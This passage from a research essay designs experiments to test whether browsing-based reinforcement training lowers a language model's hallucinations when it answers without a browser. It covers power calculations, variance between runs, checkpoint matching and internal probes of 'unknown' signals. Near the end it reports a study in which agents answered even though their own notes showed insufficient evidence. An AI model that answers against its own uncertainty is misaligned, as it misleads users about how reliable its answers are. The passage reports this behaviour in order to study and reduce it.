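(35 − 50) − (40 − 50) = −5 points.

The maths copy shows that 10 of the browsing copy's 15 points of improvement would have come from training that involved no browsing. The no-browser copy made only 1 point more errors than the browsing copy, so most of the remaining 5 points came from practising factual questions, with or without a browser. A developer who tested only the browsing copy might credit browsing with all 15 points.

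Equal accuracy rules out the simplest rival explanation, that one copy made fewer errors because it knew more answers. It also means that the browsing copy has a lower hallucination rate than the maths copy whichever denominator the researchers use, since all three trained copies answered 25% of the questions correctly.

The starting model is worth testing even though it cancels out of the calculation because both copies began from it. Testing it shows whether training reduced errors or whether one kind of practice increased them less than another.

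*AdaSearch* provides part of the needed comparison. The released version of Search-R1 and the copy trained without search both answered 27.6% of the questions correctly from memory. The published figures don't separate the other 72.4% into wrong answers and abstentions. Counting these would be an easy first step, though the two models may also differ in other details of their training, because the search model was an existing release.

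### How many questions and training runs

A fall in wrong answers from 40% to 35% is large enough to matter to users but easy to miss in a small test. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it, known as 80% power, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If each copy answers its own random sample of questions, the number needed per copy is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.40 − 0.35)² ≈ 1,470.

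The two figures in the first bracket come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last bracket is the difference to be detected. With only the 418 questions that Yang and colleagues used, the difference would have to be about 9 points to be detected.

Giving both copies the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. If exactly one copy is wrong on only 20% of the questions, about 630 are enough. Testing whether credit for abstaining has a larger effect on browsing copies than on maths copies involves four error rates instead of two, so detecting a 5-point difference takes about 2,940 questions per copy, roughly twice as many as comparing two copies on different questions.

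Adding questions is easy, however, and the larger problem is that the calculation compares two particular copies of the model rather than two kinds of training. Reinforcement learning involves chance at many points, such as the order of the questions and the attempts the model makes, so repeating a run with the same settings produces a somewhat different model.

Zhang and colleagues trained two models from scratch in ways that should have been equivalent, and the models gave wrong answers to 52.3% and 49.0% of the test questions. In another such pair, which had first learned to search by imitation, the figures were 45.4% and 43.6%. These results suggest a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points between runs, but two pairs are too few for a reliable estimate.

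If that is right, the difference between one browsing run and one maths run has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points from training alone. A 5-point gap is less than 1.8 standard deviations, short of the 1.96 needed for significance, however many questions are added. With 1,470 questions per run, the power is about 70% with four runs of each kind and above 80% with five. Using ten times as many questions (14,700) would also raise the power of four runs above 80%, about the same gain as adding one run of each kind.

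Five runs of each of the eight kinds of training would mean 40 runs, but each run would serve several comparisons. To estimate the effect of the reward averaged over the four kinds of practice, for example, researchers would compare 20 runs with the other 20. A team that could not do 40 runs could begin with browsing, maths and no-browser copies under one reward, which takes 15. Researchers should choose the main comparison in advance, because with so many possible comparisons, some difference will probably look significant by chance.

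### Matching checkpoints and varying the dose

Trained copies will rarely have the equal accuracy assumed in the example. The researchers can save versions of each copy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training and compare those with the same capability. They should match the checkpoints on one set of questions and count errors on another. Otherwise they might mistake a checkpoint's lucky score on the first set for capability.

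Matching checkpoints on capability, like computing a partial correlation, hides any benefit of browsing practice that comes through greater capability. Comparing the final copies without matching gives the total effect of the training. Comparing matched checkpoints shows whether anything besides capability contributed to that effect.

The checkpoints also show when each change happens. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training that taught models to refuse unanswerable questions. In one of them, MiMo-7B, the hallucination rate dropped quickly and levelled off before accuracy began to climb steadily, so rising accuracy is unlikely to have caused the drop. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that abstention stabilized within the first 20 to 30 of 90 training steps. Checkpoints should therefore be close together early in training,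 when caution seems to change most.

If browsing practice reduces errors, more of it should reduce them further, at least up to a point. An experiment could test this by keeping the length of training fixed and varying the share of browsing tasks, for example 0%, 25%, 50% and 100%, with mathematics for the rest. Training for longer would be a weaker test, because the model would also get more practice at everything else. If errors with the browser off fell steadily as the share of browsing rose, that would be good evidence that browsing tasks are responsible. It would not show which part of the tasks matters, because factual questions, pages and long sessions would all increase together.

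### Whether the model registers that it does not know

Error counts cannot show why a copy of the model abstains more. It may have become better at detecting gaps in its knowledge, or it may always have detected them and only now be acting on them. Researchers can look inside the network for signs that it detects these gaps.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong. It then broke the model's internal activity into many simpler signals and found some that were active almost only for known items and others almost only for unknown ones.

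These signals also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" signal, the smaller Gemma model refused almost every question, and could refuse even a question about a famous player. The model normally declined to answer questions about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when they strengthened the "known" signal. The researchers had found these signals in the version of the model without chat training, yet the same signals controlled refusals in the chat version, so chat training apparently made use of signals that already existed.

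Browsing training might teach a model to abstain when its internal "unknown" signal is active. Researchers could locate this signal in the starting model and measure it in the copies trained on browsing and those trained on maths. If the signal separated known from unknown people equally well in both groups, but only the browsing copies abstained, then browsing training would have changed how the model uses the signal. The researchers could then remove the signal from the browsing copies. If the extra abstentions disappeared, the signal probably caused them.

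A simpler tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's activity whether an answer is right. *LUMOS* (2026) describes the usual steps:

1. Pair each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, taking the incorrect one from the model's own attempts if possible.
2. Run the model on each pair and record the activity in every layer at the last piece of text.
3. Train a separate classifier for each layer.
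4. Keep the layer that works best on a second set of questions, and measure the result on a third.

For the browser-off test, the researchers would instead record the model's activity at the end of the question, before the answer begins. They would also need to know which answers the model has memorized. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) estimates this by asking each question 20 times and counting the correct responses, which separates reliable memories from lucky guesses.

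Probes of this kind can work well. The best result in *KA2L* (2026) on a set of trivia questions was 0.91. This common score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a probe may only have learned that long or unusual questions tend to be hard, so *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* compares its probes with a classifier that uses only the words and their number.

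A probe may also be unnecessary. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examined a small model that judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. The model's answers left out much of what it had worked out, but the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" ranked the valid conclusions well, with a score of 0.887. Researchers should check these probabilities before concluding that a model has hidden knowledge.

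In *MetaRAG*, Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026) use such probabilities to examine search agents. At each step, they ask the model separately whether it can answer the question confidently, and subtract the probability of "no" from that of "yes". If the model searches again after a positive score, this suggests the search was unnecessary, and if it answers after a negative score, this suggests a guess. They also used the score in training, rewarding actions that matched it only when the final answer was right. For a model with 3 billion parameters, this reward cut the average number of searches per question from 2.14 to 1.60 but left accuracy almost unchanged. In the browsing experiment, researchers would use the score only to measure how often each copy answers with the browser off despite a negative score. Training could change how a copy responds to the yes-or-no question, so they should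 also check the scores against which questions the copy can answer correctly without browsing.

Some evidence suggests that a model's factual knowledge and its tendency to admit ignorance develop separately. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) followed a model of classical Chinese through seven checkpoints. An internal measure of its factual knowledge rose steadily from 1.21 to 1.50, while the share of unfamiliar prompts on which it expressed uncertainty stayed between about 2% and 8%. The result is only suggestive because the tracking set had three items.

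*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers much stronger evidence from visual search games. In one game, an agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. If it lifts two of four cups without finding the cylinder, the cylinder must be under one of the other two. Before each move, the agent writes down which answers are still possible. The game's program determines exactly which answers fit the evidence, so it can distinguish a guess from a justified answer even when the guess is right.

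On turns when the evidence was insufficient and their own notes still listed several possibilities, the untrained models answered anyway between 3% and 68% of the time, depending on the model and game. Training with an ordinary outcome reward left accuracy below that of the untrained models on average. Sin and colleagues then used a reward that penalised answering too early, even when the guess happened to be right, and the share of such turns on which the models answered fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%.

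The agents mainly learned to keep looking while their notes listed more than one possibility. Their notes did not become consistently more accurate, and their searches did not become more informative. In these games, the reward therefore changed whether the agents acted on their uncertainty much more than how well they judged it. The games did not reward abstaining, and the agents could always look for more evidence, so the result does not show whether a web agent trained this way would admit ignorance when it cannot browse.
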